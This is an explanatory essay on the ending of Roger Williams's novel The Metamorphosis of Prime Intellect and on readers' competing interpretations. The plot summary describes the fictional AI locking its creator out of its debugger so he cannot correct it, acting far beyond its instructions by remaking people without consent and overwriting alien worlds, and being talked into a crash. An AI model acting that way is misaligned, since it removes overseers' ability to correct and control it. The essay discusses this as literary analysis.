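# The ending of Roger Williams's The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect and how readers interpret it

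## What is Prime Intellect, and why does Caroline want it gone?

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is a science fiction novel by Roger Williams, a programmer from New Orleans. In it, a computer called Prime Intellect gains control over all matter and uses that power to make humanity immortal. Nearly six hundred years later, a woman named Caroline and the computer's builder, Lawrence, break the machine and wake up young and mortal on an Earth with no other people. Readers disagree about whether this ending is happy. In *Technical Background*, an essay he posted alongside the novel, Williams writes that he does not want to join Caroline and Lawrence there.

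Williams outlined the story in 1982, while he was at college, but realized he had no idea how to finish it and put it away for more than a decade. By 1994 he had lost the outline, but a vivid dream that year led him to return to the story and write the first chapter. He wrote the others in bursts, the last about a year after the first. He estimates that the writing itself took about fourteen days.

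The book then sat unpublished until 2002. By then Williams was posting essays and stories as "localroger" on the discussion site Kuro5hin. He says on his home page that people talked him into putting the novel online, and that the site's founder, Rusty Foster, offered to host it. By April 2003, Williams estimated that between 5,000 and 10,000 people had read it. It is still free, and it carries a warning about extreme sex and violence, which the first chapter justifies.

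The long gap between outline and book explains why the story takes place in an alternate past, with Prime Intellect switched on around 1988, and why Lawrence writes and debugs its mind by hand like any other software. Williams says he doesn't find this a realistic picture of how AI will develop, but that the plot needs it, especially for the move into the last chapter.

### The Three Laws

Lawrence takes his safety rules from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids the machine to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the First Law. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the other two.

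Most of the plot follows from the First Law's clause about inaction. Prime Intellect must not only avoid harming people but also prevent any harm it knows about and is able to stop, so its duties grow along with its powers. Those duties are limited while it is only a face on a television screen. After a man with a rifle opens fire in a TV studio, it refuses to appear on stage with Lawrence again. Lawrence says he will order it to, and it replies that it cannot. He is annoyed but also quite proud, because no machine had ever acted on the First Law before.

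Lawrence also had to define "human being" for the machine. His definition excluded animals and aliens, which probably seemed harmless at the time.

### From the Correlation Effect to the Night of Miracles

Prime Intellect gets its powers from the Correlation Effect, a fictional phenomenon that Williams based on a real component, the tunnel diode. In a tunnel diode, electrons appear on the far side of an insulating barrier without crossing the space between. In the novel, these diodes also influence one another at a distance, so signals can pass instantly between chips. ChipTec, the company that discovers the effect, had hoped it would make the stars accessible, but can only make it work over about six miles and uses it to build a very fast computer instead.

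Lawrence is the obvious person to build one. His earlier machines ran on huge numbers of small processors. In the largest, nine-tenths of the circuitry only carried messages between processors, most of which sat idle waiting their turn. Instant signalling removes that bottleneck. ChipTec spends $126 million on the prototype, but the military turns out to want the software without the Laws. Lawrence refuses, and the company gives him two months before it shuts the project down.

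Prime Intellect sees that its existence and Lawrence's job are at risk, so it asks for ChipTec's test data. In less than a minute it works out that the effect has unlimited range and that the chips it already runs on can move matter. It tests this on Lawrence's briefcase. Then, without asking him, it sends a military adviser who has stormed into the room back to where he came from.

Lawrence opens the Debugger, which lets him read and edit the links between the machine's concepts. He tries to add three rules, each defining a violation of the First Law "of severity two". Severity one covers directly causing a death.

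| What Lawrence tries to forbid | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing a person's position, body or any other characteristic without permission | Accepted |
| Reading a person's mind in order to understand or predict behavior | Accepted |
| Using any technology to alter a person's surroundings without permission | Refused |

Prime Intellect refuses the third rule because it would conflict with something the First Law is already making it do. It is trying to save a patient whose heart has stopped in a hospital less than two kilometers away.

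The patient is Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has tumors in every organ. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has spent years stealing her painkillers to trade for cocaine, so Caroline's chart records a tolerance for narcotics that she doesn't have. While AnneMarie is at lunch, another nurse gives Caroline the dose on the chart, which stops her heart. Prime Intellect, which knows almost nothing about human bodies, restarts it by copying the rhythm of AnneMarie's. It then removes the morphine molecule by molecule, without noticing that Caroline's pain is coming back, and then removes the cancer.

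To keep Caroline alive, Prime Intellect needs more computing power, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon and becomes about ten times as powerful. It reads a medical encyclopedia and learns that Caroline is ill mostly because she is old. Everyone else on Earth is aging too. Within hours it also disarms every nuclear weapon on Earth by replacing all radioactive material with something harmless. Williams calls this the Night of Miracles.

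Lawrence could perhaps have stopped Prime Intellect. He thinks of the circuit breakers in the basement while there is still a fair chance that they would work, but he can't bring himself to kill the thing he has spent his life making. Centuries later he tells Caroline that he would have pulled the plug if he had suspected how much power it would collect. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier chapter, where he understands the possible consequences and goes outside for a walk. Williams writes in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, another essay on his site, that Lawrence allowed the machine to get out of control when he might have prevented it.

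That same night, while it is still working on Caroline, Prime Intellect restricts his access to the Debugger, so from then on he can look at its mind but not change it. When Caroline asks him why, he says that it fears the possible consequences. The Second Law would require it to obey an order to let him back in, but the First Law takes precedence.

### The Change, and who paid for it

In the novel, the universe is a kind of computer, and Prime Intellect later learns to reprogram it. In an event called the Change, it replaces the physical universe with Cyberspace, a computed world that keeps only the features people have a use for. Light there, for instance, is calculated by the sort of ray tracing used in computer graphics, and the finer effects of real light are missing unless somebody requests them. Cyberspace needs so much less computation that Prime Intellect can attend to every person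 all the time. People can have any surroundings and any body they like, and the population has reached fourteen trillion by the time the novel opens.

The fan wiki TV Tropes says that the point was to keep anyone from coming to any harm, which follows quite directly from the First Law. Once the machine can prevent aging and accidents, allowing them counts as harm through inaction. A person who asks to be allowed to die is giving it an order, and obeying orders ranks below preventing harm, however the request is worded. Prime Intellect is doing exactly what Lawrence told it to do, with far more power than he had in mind when he wrote the rules.

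The same reasoning leads Prime Intellect to eliminate alien life. When Caroline asks about it, six centuries after the Change, Prime Intellect tells her that 14,623 other planets had life of some kind, and that on 429 of them it was complex enough that it might have learned to use technology. Prime Intellect recorded all of these worlds as "static copies", frozen backups in which nothing lives, and overwrote the originals. Lawrence explains that aliens with technology might one day do to humanity what Prime Intellect has done to them, which is a very small risk of a very great harm. Because the aliens aren't human by Lawrence's definition, their interests don't count, so even a remote danger to humanity is enough reason to act against them.

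Prime Intellect also keeps Earth's animals in storage and wakes individual ones, such as dogs, when somebody needs one. It tells Caroline this is consistent with how people treated animals before.

Lawrence insists that the alien worlds are inactive, not gone. When Caroline asks how likely they are to become active again, he says "Not much", and she tells him that then they're dead. Her argument seems stronger, because he has tried and failed to get the machine to restart them.

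### What Caroline has against it

Caroline is 690 when the story begins, and her complaint long predates her discovery of the aliens. Prime Intellect made her young again without asking, and she still considers it a violation. She lives in a blank white space with a floor and gravity, owns nothing, and types her commands on a keyboard so that she won't start thinking of the machine as a person. She feels that anything it gave her would not really be hers. She built her strength and skills through exercise and practice, and she resents having to ask for even the little she needs.

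Caroline occupies herself by dying for sport. She is the champion of the Death Jockeys, who undergo violent deaths before an audience and compete on inventiveness. Each uses a Death Contract, which instructs Prime Intellect not to interfere until the moment of death, when it restores them unhurt. The contract is an order under the Second Law, and Prime Intellect tolerates it because no one stays dead. Caroline once infected herself with rabies, which damaged her brain so badly that Prime Intellect needed fifty-six hours to piece her back together from temporary records. It has not allowed anything similar since.

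In a February 2003 review for the technology site Slashdot, a reader signing as loucura! took Caroline to be someone who truly wants to die and whom Prime Intellect has robbed of her death. That is probably half right, since she does think she has lost something by being unable to die. But when she comes back from the rabies, she is upset because she can't remember the experience, and Williams describes the sport as an outlet for her rage in which pain, at least, is still real. When a young rival protests that it's only a game, she answers that this is exactly the problem. Her daydreams at this stage are about hurting Prime Intellect. Williams writes more broadly that Caroline, Lawrence and a murderer named Fred are all angry because they can no longer grow in any direction that interests them.

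Caroline also has a grievance on the aliens' behalf. She can't sleep after she hears how many there were, and they are the first thing she confronts Lawrence about when they meet.

### AnneMarie and the wireheads

After the Change, Caroline took revenge on AnneMarie, the nurse who had left her in agony for years. She used persuasion and a Death Contract with no time limit to lure AnneMarie into an ordeal that drove her insane. AnneMarie ended up as what Williams calls a wirehead, a person whose brain's pleasure centers are stimulated directly and endlessly, so that she never does anything else.

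Prime Intellect permits this even though Lawrence forbade it to read minds, because his rule only stops the machine from working out for itself what goes on in someone's head. "Stimulate this neuron" is a request for a simple physical act, and the Second Law obliges Prime Intellect to carry it out. People find the right neurons by trial and error, then stop asking for anything different. The rule may even make matters worse, since it bars Prime Intellect from looking inside their minds to see whether they are still people in the usual sense.

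AnneMarie's case troubled Prime Intellect enough that it began to require a time limit on every Death Contract. It still treats her as human, but with doubts that Caroline will eventually use to break it.

She doesn't know this when she sets out to find Lawrence. He has withdrawn to an island on a small planet of his own, where he screens visitors with an ordeal that almost nobody completes. Visitors are expected to repair a wrecked spaceship and fly it to him, but Caroline builds a boat from the parts and spends 186 days rowing and sailing to his beach. She has come to denounce the man who controls Prime Intellect, but she finds a tired hermit who has spent nearly six centuries watching numbers on an old television set, worried that the machine may be unstable and unable to correct it if it is. He admits that he made a terrible mistake. She finds it hard to keep shouting at him, so she asks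 him to show her how the machine works.

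## How does the novel end?

Lawrence doesn't want to show Caroline. He thinks it could be dangerous for her to know too much, because Prime Intellect gives her a great deal of attention and treats her as an early sign of where people in general are heading. But he also feels he owes her something after such a long trip, and she is in no hurry, so in the end he teaches her.

Lawrence doesn't control Prime Intellect, though Caroline had assumed he did. He can't remove the Three Laws, get the aliens restarted or say whether the machine is stable. It locked him out after running for only about a month, and his earlier machines were too simple to run into the ethical paradoxes that worry him, so he never got to test how it would handle them.

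Lawrence explains this under a night sky that is also a diagram of Prime Intellect's mind. Each star is a concept, the lines are the links between concepts, and the First Law is the pole star. When Lawrence calls up Caroline's name, a whole network lights up, with a lot of static around AnneMarie. He also mentions, thinking Caroline already knows, that her overdose set off the Night of Miracles. Caroline, who has hated the Change for nearly six hundred years, has to fight the urge to vomit when she learns that she helped to cause it.

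### The Action Potential

Lawrence's old television displays numbers called Action Potentials, one for each of the Three Laws. For anything Prime Intellect might do, the number is a fraction:

Action Potential = impact under the Law of acting ÷ impact under the Law of not acting

"Impact" seems to mean something like harm, or how serious the violation is. When the fraction is above one, acting would be worse than doing nothing, so Prime Intellect can leave things as they are. When it is below one, Prime Intellect has to act. For most questions the number is very large or very small, so the answer is clear.

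Death Contracts are one of the few cases where Prime Intellect's decision is close. If a Death Jockey changes their mind halfway through, Prime Intellect has to weigh the contract against the person's new wish to get out. The result used to be 1.12. After AnneMarie's breakdown it dropped to 0.99, which would presumably have ended the sport, because Prime Intellect would have had to step in every time. Requiring a time limit raised it to 1.06, where it has stayed.

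A value near one can occur even when a lot is at stake. Lawrence once tricked Prime Intellect into displaying the value for letting him read the code it has run on since the Change. It was 1.065, but the potentials behind that fraction were enormous. Prime Intellect was very afraid to show him the code and only slightly less afraid not to.

Then he asks for the Action Potential of reversing the Change, and the screen shows 4.6. Caroline gasps, mostly because it had never occurred to her that the machine might consider reversing it.

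The number has been falling for 590 years. AnneMarie's breakdown alone took it from 37 to about 12. Lawrence gives two reasons for the decline:

- **The aliens.** Lawrence says that there were a lot more of them than there were humans at the time of the Change. They didn't count as human then, but people have since turned themselves into animals or given up bodies altogether, and the stranger people get, the more human the aliens look.
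- **The people who may have stopped being people.** If wireheads, Death Jockeys and minds without bodies are no longer human, then Prime Intellect has in a sense let them die, and the Change is to blame.

Both depend on what counts as human, and Prime Intellect has no fixed test for that. It could once go by things like DNA and language, but people in Cyberspace can drop the bodies they were born in. Lawrence thinks it now relies on history, so that a human is something that started out as a body, became a mind, and keeps asking Prime Intellect to satisfy its desires. The Laws require Prime Intellect to do things for humans, and it recognizes humans as the ones it does things for. Caroline points out that this is circular, and Lawrence agrees that this is the problem.

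### How Caroline talks the number down

By this point Lawrence, who has had no company for 138 years, is telling Caroline his most dangerous secrets without noticing. She keeps her face straight because she thinks he'll stop talking if he guesses what she has in mind. Prime Intellect can hear her if she speaks to it. It won't reply under the terms of her visit, but she can read its response off the television.

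So she stops talking to Lawrence and addresses the machine.

| What happens | Action Potential for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Lawrence calls up the number | 4.6 |
| Caroline says that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because humans need something to fight and work for | 3.8 |
| She says that some people might be human again if the Change were reversed, but that it's too late for those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
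| She says that wireheading is a black hole: no one comes back, more people will fall in, and Prime Intellect will have to help them do it | 2.8 |
| She says that, given enough time, everybody will fall in | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will cause far more death than it prevented | Swings between 1.1 and 1.3, settles at 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure center | 1.000, then 0.999 |

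Caroline accepts that Prime Intellect has to prevent death, but argues that it has been counting the deaths wrongly. The fan wiki TV Tropes files this scene under "Logic Bomb", its label for crashing a computer with a contradiction, which fits the result better than her argument.

Caroline's most effective line is her prediction that everybody will eventually end up as a wirehead. When she says it, the number halves. Whether or not she's right, Prime Intellect would have trouble dismissing the prediction. Lawrence's ban on mind-reading still applies, so it can't look inside fourteen trillion heads to find out who is likely to give up on the world. It has to go by what people do and say, and the person it watches most closely is telling it that she stopped being human centuries ago. The novel never spells this out, but it would explain why a machine so much smarter than Caroline listens to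 her.

In a 2019 Goodreads review, a reader named Matheus wrote that the climax didn't make much sense and was quite rushed. Caroline does take only about five minutes to bring about what Lawrence had worked for years to prevent. But the number had already fallen from 37 to 4.6 before she started, so the change was under way.

### Lawrence pushes it over the edge

Caroline runs out of things to say when the number is at 1.12. She knows this isn't close enough, because the number for Death Contracts has been at 1.06 for a very long time without causing a crisis. She tells Lawrence he'll have to do the rest.

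Lawrence has objected all along that there aren't enough resources to undo the Change. He says forcing Prime Intellect to try will only crash it, and most likely everything will lock up and nothing will ever happen again. Caroline answers that he started this and has to stop it. Even if Prime Intellect can't restart the human race, she says, it might be able to restart the aliens, and maybe they'll do a better job. She doesn't promise that humanity will survive, and nobody consults the other fourteen trillion people.

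Lawrence gives in anyway. He thinks about the six centuries he has spent on an island watching numbers and wonders what kind of life that was. He also comes to believe Caroline's prediction, which leaves him a choice between prolonging things and ending them quickly. But it doesn't feel like a choice when he finally acts. He realizes that he has never had free will, and the need to act overwhelms him. Lawrence described Prime Intellect in much the same way, as unable to keep from acting once a number drops below one. Caroline had already suspected that there were Action Potentials in his head too.

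Lawrence says aloud that he agrees with Caroline, and the number falls to 1.002. His opinion probably counts for more because Prime Intellect puts him in a category of his own. One of his early machines had told a reporter that it would put its owner's wishes before the reporter's.

Then Lawrence, who built Prime Intellect, orders it to stimulate the neurons in his pleasure center one at a time and remember the ones he likes. This is how people become wireheads, and the Second Law requires Prime Intellect to help. Caroline has just described wireheading as a kind of death that will eventually claim everyone. The number on the screen drops from 1.000 to 0.999.

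### Why this breaks Prime Intellect

If the value is below one, Prime Intellect must reverse the Change, but it lacks the resources. Caroline suggests that it might have had enough a few hundred years earlier. That makes sense if the problem is population growth, since Cyberspace can hold far more people than the physical world for the same amount of computing. The First Law's clause about inaction also prevents Prime Intellect from giving up, so every option now violates its highest-priority rule.

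Lawrence had earlier explained to Caroline what a conflict like this would have done to the original machine at ChipTec. The part of the program that weighs the conflict would crash on whichever processor was running it. Prime Intellect would assign the job to more processors, which would also crash, until none were left. The central program would then wait forever for an answer from copies that no longer existed, with no processors free to clean up. Lawrence would have seen an error message on his monitor and loaded a backup.

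Since the Night of Miracles there have been billions of copies of Prime Intellect, arranged in a hierarchy. If one crashes, it eventually brings down every copy below it, but a copy higher up can clear it out and restart it. This sometimes happens when the Death Jockeys act up. The top copy, which descends directly from the original hardware, has no copy above it to restart it. Lawrence can't load a backup this time, because he is living inside the system that is crashing.

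The top copy is also the one that reports to Lawrence and takes a strong interest in Caroline, so the two of them have been arguing with the only one of the billions of copies whose failure is permanent.

Lawrence's walkthrough doesn't fully match what Caroline does, because it described a crash under the Second Law and she has created a conflict under the First. He clearly expects the same outcome, and he has two other reasons to worry. First, 0.999 is barely below the threshold of one. He had warned her that acting on a number this close to one can push it back across, trapping the software in an endless loop. Second, Prime Intellect converted its own code to run on completely different hardware at the time of the Change. Lawrence compares this to translating a Russian novel into English and then having the novel translate itself into Japanese. An error handler that rarely runs is the sort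 of thing that could have been lost in the conversion, and Prime Intellect has never let him check.

Caroline's experience is less orderly. The house and the palm trees disappear, the sky boils, and Lawrence circles her faster and faster. Her thoughts race until they hold no emotion. Then her body disappears too, and chapter seven ends when she can perceive only strange symbols that she feels she ought to recognize.

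In his essay on the Singularity, Williams says that at first glance Prime Intellect "just plain breaks when they overload it", or goes mad and abandons its goals.

### After the Fall

In chapter eight, Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and mortal on an Earth with no other people and no trace of civilization left.

Nobody predicted this outcome. Lawrence thought everything would most likely freeze forever. A true reversal of the Change would have brought back the cities and the billions of people alive in 1988. Instead, Lawrence and Caroline are alone on a working planet, and the novel doesn't explain why they are the only two people there or why they are young again. Caroline had told Prime Intellect that humans need something to fight and work for, which she and Lawrence now have.

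Lawrence believes that everyone else is dead, although Williams, in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, describes an unfinished sequel in which everybody wakes up in Cyberspace. If Lawrence is right, then by the novel's own population figure trillions of people have died. Matheus accuses Caroline of killing billions and wonders in brackets whether it should be trillions. It would therefore be misleading to say that humanity goes back to nature at the end of the book, since only two people do, and as far as they know they are the only ones left.

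The novel also never says whether any of the four hundred alien worlds came back. Caroline first sought out Lawrence because of the aliens, and the chance of reviving them was her last argument for crashing the machine. She and Lawrence can't find out what happened to them, since they don't even have a telescope.

Caroline and Lawrence walk to Arkansas, where she comes from. They have children there and found a small community. The repopulation involves incest and the sexual abuse of a child, over Lawrence's objections.

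### The ban on technology

Caroline decides that her descendants will do without technology, and she won't even teach them about the bow. According to TV Tropes, she sees technology as a slippery slope that leads to something like Prime Intellect, with the invention of the bow as the first step.

Caroline's objection to the bow is much stricter than anything in Williams's own account of what is wrong with technology. In his technical essay, he contrasts primitive tools, which get used up, with modern projects, which people build once and expect to be finished with. His example is a spear, which eventually breaks, so somebody has to make another, and the maker's children have to learn the skill again. He thinks people are good at this kind of work and find it satisfying. Bows break too, so by his reasoning a bow should be perfectly safe. Caroline seems less concerned about the bow than about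 the habit of looking for a better weapon.

The weakness of Caroline's plan is that she can refuse to teach people about the bow but can't stop them from inventing it. According to TV Tropes, the dying Caroline expects one of her descendants to invent it eventually and hopes that it takes a long time.

Keeping quiet about technology may not even delay its return for long. In a review reposted on another site in 2024, Paul Samael suspects that Caroline only makes people more curious about technology by discouraging interest in it, because they tend to want what they can't have. Caroline should understand this, since she lived in a world where she could have anything except death and spent centuries getting as close to death as she could.

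### What Caroline is unsure of

The last chapter dates events from the Fall, when Prime Intellect's world collapsed. Lawrence dies in year 42, and Caroline outlives him by more than three decades.

In year 73, when Caroline is dying herself, she tells the whole story to her daughter Nugget and has her promise to keep it secret. This is odd after she has hidden so much for so long. If she thought the knowledge was simply dangerous, the safest course would have been to let it die with her, and now the secret depends on Nugget keeping her promise. Perhaps Caroline can't bear for nobody to know what happened. She has lived for more than 760 years, and no one else alive remembers the world before the Fall.

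As the years go by, Caroline questions whether she did the right thing. Life is hard for her descendants, and they could use the knowledge she is keeping from them. They may also rediscover technology eventually, in which case their hardship will have achieved only a delay.

The science fiction author William Hertling, reviewing the book on Goodreads in 2012, called the ending clearly satisfying for Caroline but only partly so for him, because she is such a flawed person. He's probably right that she prefers Arkansas to Cyberspace, but "clearly satisfying" is too strong given her doubts. Williams writes that the book ends with a question he doesn't have an answer for.

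## Does the ending endorse giving up a utopia run by AI?

Many readers find an answer to the book's question, despite what Williams says. Some take the ending as a recommendation to go back to nature. Others think Caroline has committed the worst crime in history. Williams has suggested that she may never have left Cyberspace.

Most of these opinions come from the book site Goodreads, where the novel has 753 reviews. They show that some readers hold a view, but not how common it is, since people choose whether to post. About 74% of raters gave the book four or five stars, but this doesn't show how many agree with its message, since a reader can admire a book and reject its message. Some readers doubt that it has a message at all. A reviewer called Science and Fiction suspected in February 2025 that the AI plot was a gimmick to justify the violence.

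### The case that the book sides with Caroline

In a December 2025 Goodreads review, Brian found the novel well worth reading but mostly disagreed with it. Brian thought the story not only examines but advocates a belief common in science fiction, that people need struggle and pain to find meaning, but acknowledged possibly missing some irony. Radu wrote in 2014 that the book ends in "a rather luddite chapter" and found this strange because most of its fans love technology.

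According to TV Tropes, the novel's premise is that human brains, which evolved for hunting and gathering in Africa, can't cope with the results of their own inventions. In *Summary*, a page of notes on the novel, Miessler (2015) drew the gentler lesson that happiness seems to come from succeeding in the face of struggle.

It's easy to see why some readers think the ending endorses giving up the utopia. Chapter eight opens with birdsong. Lawrence wakes up in despair, but within about a week he is content and falling in love. Caroline tells him that she is very happy, has no more interest in dying for sport, and wants this life to go on as long as possible. She had spent centuries getting herself killed, so her wish to live once she can really die is a strong endorsement of the change.

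When Lawrence blames himself for Prime Intellect, Caroline replies that their whole culture built it. She says that if he hadn't, somebody else would have built something similar, perhaps thousands of years later, and reached the same dead end. If she's right, better safety rules would not have helped, and the only way to avoid that dead end is to stop technology early.

But Caroline says this to a man who is sobbing, and Williams doesn't seem to agree with her. In his essay on the Singularity, he puts much of the blame on bad engineering. Prime Intellect has no ethical system of its own, only rules about what people want right now, though Lawrence's design would have let him install something sturdier. Williams even reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Caroline's, writing that we need such machines because humanity has reached the limit of what its own values can sanely handle.

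A reader can therefore take the ending as a verdict on this particular machine. The publisher's blurb quotes Marc Donner, a computer scientist who reviewed the novel for *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2004, on the contradictions the novel brings out in Asimov's laws. Such contradictions are a reason to write better laws, not to give up technology as basic as the bow and arrow. In 2021, Kristóf Gazsó thought the story showed even a well-meaning superintelligence leading to misery, but concluded only that we need to be careful about general AI.

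In a 2022 Goodreads review, Gavin says the novel is primitivist, meaning that it favors a return to life before civilization, but that Williams himself is not. On this reading, Williams is trying out the idea that technology takes away people's agency and their need to struggle, and he pushes it to its extreme. Gavin took off a star for the book being more simplistic than its author.

This is probably the best version of the argument, and Williams comes close to confirming it. In *Technical Background*, he writes that the story makes a deeply depressing point about humans and technology. He didn't really agree with that point in 1994, which is one reason he never tried very hard to get the book published. He now calls it valid and worth considering, though he stops short of saying he believes it.

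Even so, the novel doesn't make the new life look very attractive. In the first weeks, Caroline says she is happy because she has no choices to make, and she already fears losing her focus when the choices come back. She could settle comfortably where they are, but she decides to walk about a thousand miles to Arkansas, which could kill them both, because she would get bored otherwise. Living in nature isn't enough for her without a project.

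The incest and child abuse that follow are much worse, and by Caroline's last day her people are so few that a single disease could wipe them out. If Williams had wanted to persuade readers that Stone Age life was better, he could have ended the chapter after its first few pages.

### The question Williams leaves open

Williams says he likes technology and points out that he used it to write the book. He puts "paradise" in quotation marks when he refers to Caroline and Lawrence's new home. He adds that the novel pointedly leaves its closing question unanswered, perhaps because there is no answer.

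He never says what the question is. The best candidate is in the novel's closing paragraphs. Lawrence disliked Caroline's plan to keep their descendants ignorant but went along with it because he already knew that the other way didn't work. Williams then asks, "If this way didn't work either, what would it mean?" and Caroline dies without finding out.

On this reading, the novel is about whether people can live well in Cyberspace, the wilderness, or anything else they might build, rather than about which they should choose. That fits the end of *Technical Background*, where Williams hopes that people will find a stable way to live before their growth runs out.

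Caroline's final thoughts support him. She would become young again and go back to her people if she could, because they need her. Some of them will die, since hunters without bows have to get close enough for the animals to strike back. Lawrence thought she was behaving like a "snide Prometheus", after the figure in Greek myth who gave humans fire. She could have taught them metalworking and steam power, but she let them struggle instead.

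Caroline also reflects that playing God is a pain and that it's no wonder Lawrence went a little strange in Cyberspace. She hated Prime Intellect for deciding what was good for her without asking, but she has since spent decades deciding what her descendants are allowed to know. It would be odd for Williams to have her notice the resemblance on the day she dies if he meant her plan as the right answer.

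Although Caroline is unsure about what she replaced the utopia with, she is sure that the utopia was bad. When she tells her daughter about Cyberspace, she calls it the worst thing ever, because nothing mattered there. A person could wish a tattoo away in a moment, whereas she will die with the ones she has now.

Williams does little to correct her. Gavin complains that Williams describes only the angriest and most extreme inhabitants of Cyberspace and leaves out how the trillions of others live. That seems fair, because a reader would need to know much more about the people who were content in the utopia to judge whether it was worth keeping.

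Both views appear on one web page. *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014), a post on Uros Nedic's blog that also appears on Goodreads under Hugo Sereno Ferreira's name, calls the novel well written but philosophically simplistic. It contrasts Williams with the novelist Greg Egan, who imagines whole societies that find reasons to live without death. In the review's reading, Williams portrays life beyond the human condition as cold and meaningless.

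A 2017 addendum quotes Michael Uhall, whose philosophical review treats the story as a set of questions about whether humanity can exist without conflicts and constraints, whether those give life its meaning, and whether people could change so much that they stop being human. He thinks stories of this kind always return to these questions, but he doesn't answer them in the quoted passage.

The post is right that Williams never imagines a good life in Cyberspace. But Uhall's approach fits the last chapter better, since the failure of one way of life doesn't prove that the opposite will work.

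### Caroline as the villain

Matheus, writing on Goodreads in 2019, calls Caroline the real villain of the story. Matheus argues that she destroyed a perfect world because she was in a bad mood, and that she was too proud to ask Prime Intellect to take away her sense of meaninglessness. Matheus adds that most other people seemed to have adapted well, and that she and Lawrence have condemned the species to thousands of years of savagery.

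Matheus doesn't think Williams sees Caroline this way. The review attacks the novel for its "primitivism moral", so Matheus believes the book is on Caroline's side and is wrong to be. There is also some support for the stronger claim that Williams wrote her as a villain. She drove AnneMarie insane. When she realizes they are back on Earth, she knocks Lawrence flat and yells at him to tell her whether it worked. He sobs that he has killed everyone, and she tells him to get it out of his system. She then talks about blame, culture and staying alive, but says nothing about the dead.

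Other readers disliked her without going that far. Alicia Mogollon found her controlling, petty and too stuck in her own ideology to think critically. Gavin called her a failure who has learned no wisdom in six hundred years and whose one virtue is stubbornness. The Slashdot reviewer loucura! was kinder, and thought that readers would at first dismiss her as a Luddite although she is very complex.

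In the most careful criticism, William Hertling argues that an outcome that satisfies Caroline probably wouldn't satisfy most people. Whether or not she is a murderer, her happiness is poor evidence about anyone else's. She has spent centuries practicing survival in the wild with no equipment, so an empty Earth suits her about as well as anywhere could. Lawrence doubts that he would have lasted more than a few days alone.

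Caroline's main defense is her prediction that everyone in Cyberspace would eventually become a wirehead. If she is right, she ended a disaster that was already happening. Williams partly supports her, writing that the story implicitly treats wireheads as no longer existing, even though they still use memory and processing time.

But the prediction covers fourteen trillion people, and Caroline had no way to check it. Even if all of them would eventually give up, most presumably hadn't yet. Expecting people to give up in a few thousand years is a weak reason to kill them now.

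Matheus's alternative, asking Prime Intellect to remove Caroline's unhappiness, would mean having her mind altered until she stopped objecting, which is uncomfortably close to wireheading. She had good reason to refuse that, but she could have refused for herself without ending the world for everybody else.

So it's hard to clear her of blame if the facts are as Lawrence understands them, including the deaths of trillions of people, though he may be wrong about the deaths.

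### Whether the new Earth is real

When Caroline first wakes up, she assumes somebody designed the world she is in, and is impressed by how much work went into it. Lawrence changes her mind by pointing to a bright arc in the patch of light and shade under a tree. Most of the shadow's blur comes from the sun being a disc instead of a point, but the arc is a diffraction band, which appears because light spreads slightly as it passes the sharp edge of a leaf.

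Cyberspace's ray-traced light shows diffraction only if somebody asks for it, and neither of them has, so Lawrence concludes that they are on the real Earth and probably mortal.

Lawrence has other clues. The holes in the ground match the basements of ChipTec's buildings, and Caroline woke up in what was probably her hospital, near a slab carved with "Experimental Therapy Wing". He had been nearsighted since he was five, but his vision is now perfect. An ordinary return to youth would have kept the defect, so he thinks Prime Intellect lost the records of their bodies and regrew them from DNA.

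All this is good evidence that the landscape isn't ordinary Cyberspace, but it doesn't do much to rule out a deliberate imitation. Prime Intellect could always produce diffraction and only left it out to save work. If it wanted to convince Lawrence, it would know he might check the light, because he knew how the light worked. It could fake basements and good eyesight just as easily.

Lawrence also says that this world is "represented at a molecular level", which sounds like a description of a very detailed simulation. But the physical universe in this novel is itself a kind of computer, so the difference between "real" and "simulated" is smaller than usual. The practical difference is whether Prime Intellect is still in charge and whether people who die stay dead.

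In his Singularity essay, Williams describes Caroline and Lawrence as "apparently stripped of their immortality" and imagines an unwritten chapter nine in which they wake up in Cyberspace. In that case, Prime Intellect's real malfunction was that it had been built to meet the wrong needs, and chapter eight might show it working out how to keep people happy in the long term. It would have learned that it can't rely entirely on what people think they need. It would also have to deal with a furious Caroline, and Williams suggests that it might arrange a controlled forgetting.

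He then goes further and suggests that the novel may be a creation myth whose events happened in the real world many thousands of years ago. He calls this the "Shaggy God" conclusion, after science fiction fans' joke name for disguised Bible stories. The ending fits that description rather well, since it leaves a naked young couple alone on an empty Earth.

The simulation would also solve a problem in Lawrence's account that Williams doesn't mention, which is that a machine bound to keep humans from harm saved two people and lost trillions. Its behavior makes much more sense if it kept everybody else safe and gave two unhappy people the hard life that Caroline had told it humans need. A single planet for two people would also take far less computing power than restoring everybody.

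On the other hand, a crashing machine may not follow its rules, and Lawrence blames the outcome on some automatic process. The novel ends with Caroline slipping under the water and finding darkness, with no hint that she wakes up. This fits a permanent death, although chapter nine could start from the same point.

Williams's unfinished sequel, *The Transmigration of Prime Intellect*, starts from the same awakening in Cyberspace, though he warns that "it won't be quite that simple". Two new characters would succeed where Caroline and Lawrence failed, but with bad consequences they never suspected. The children from chapter eight would also appear, so he seems to regard them as people in their own right who don't exist only for their parents' benefit.

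He had planned to finish the book in 2007 but wrote only about a third of it. He says this was partly because he had started experimenting with building materials, which gave him a sense of purpose and made it harder to write about people who have none. The excerpt he posted is set before the Change and gives no clue about the ending. In January 2017, his home page was announcing a different work, *The Mortal Passage Trilogy*.

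If the new Earth is a simulation, the utopia continues and Prime Intellect has just added a harsher version of it. In that case, Caroline hasn't killed trillions of people, although she was willing to take that risk, and her ban on the bow protects no one. Whether readers see her as a villain, a liberator or the subject of an experiment therefore depends on how seriously they take a chapter that Williams never wrote.

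### How much Williams's later remarks should count

Williams wrote the Singularity essay after the novel, as he begins it with what has happened since he wrote the book. The essay also takes the idea that immortal people might need a periodic reset from *Vanilla Sky*, a film released in December 2001, years after he wrote the last chapter. So at least some of his explanation can't have been in his mind when he wrote chapter eight. The sequel is later still, and Williams says he decided he had something else to say about this universe only a few months after the novel went online.

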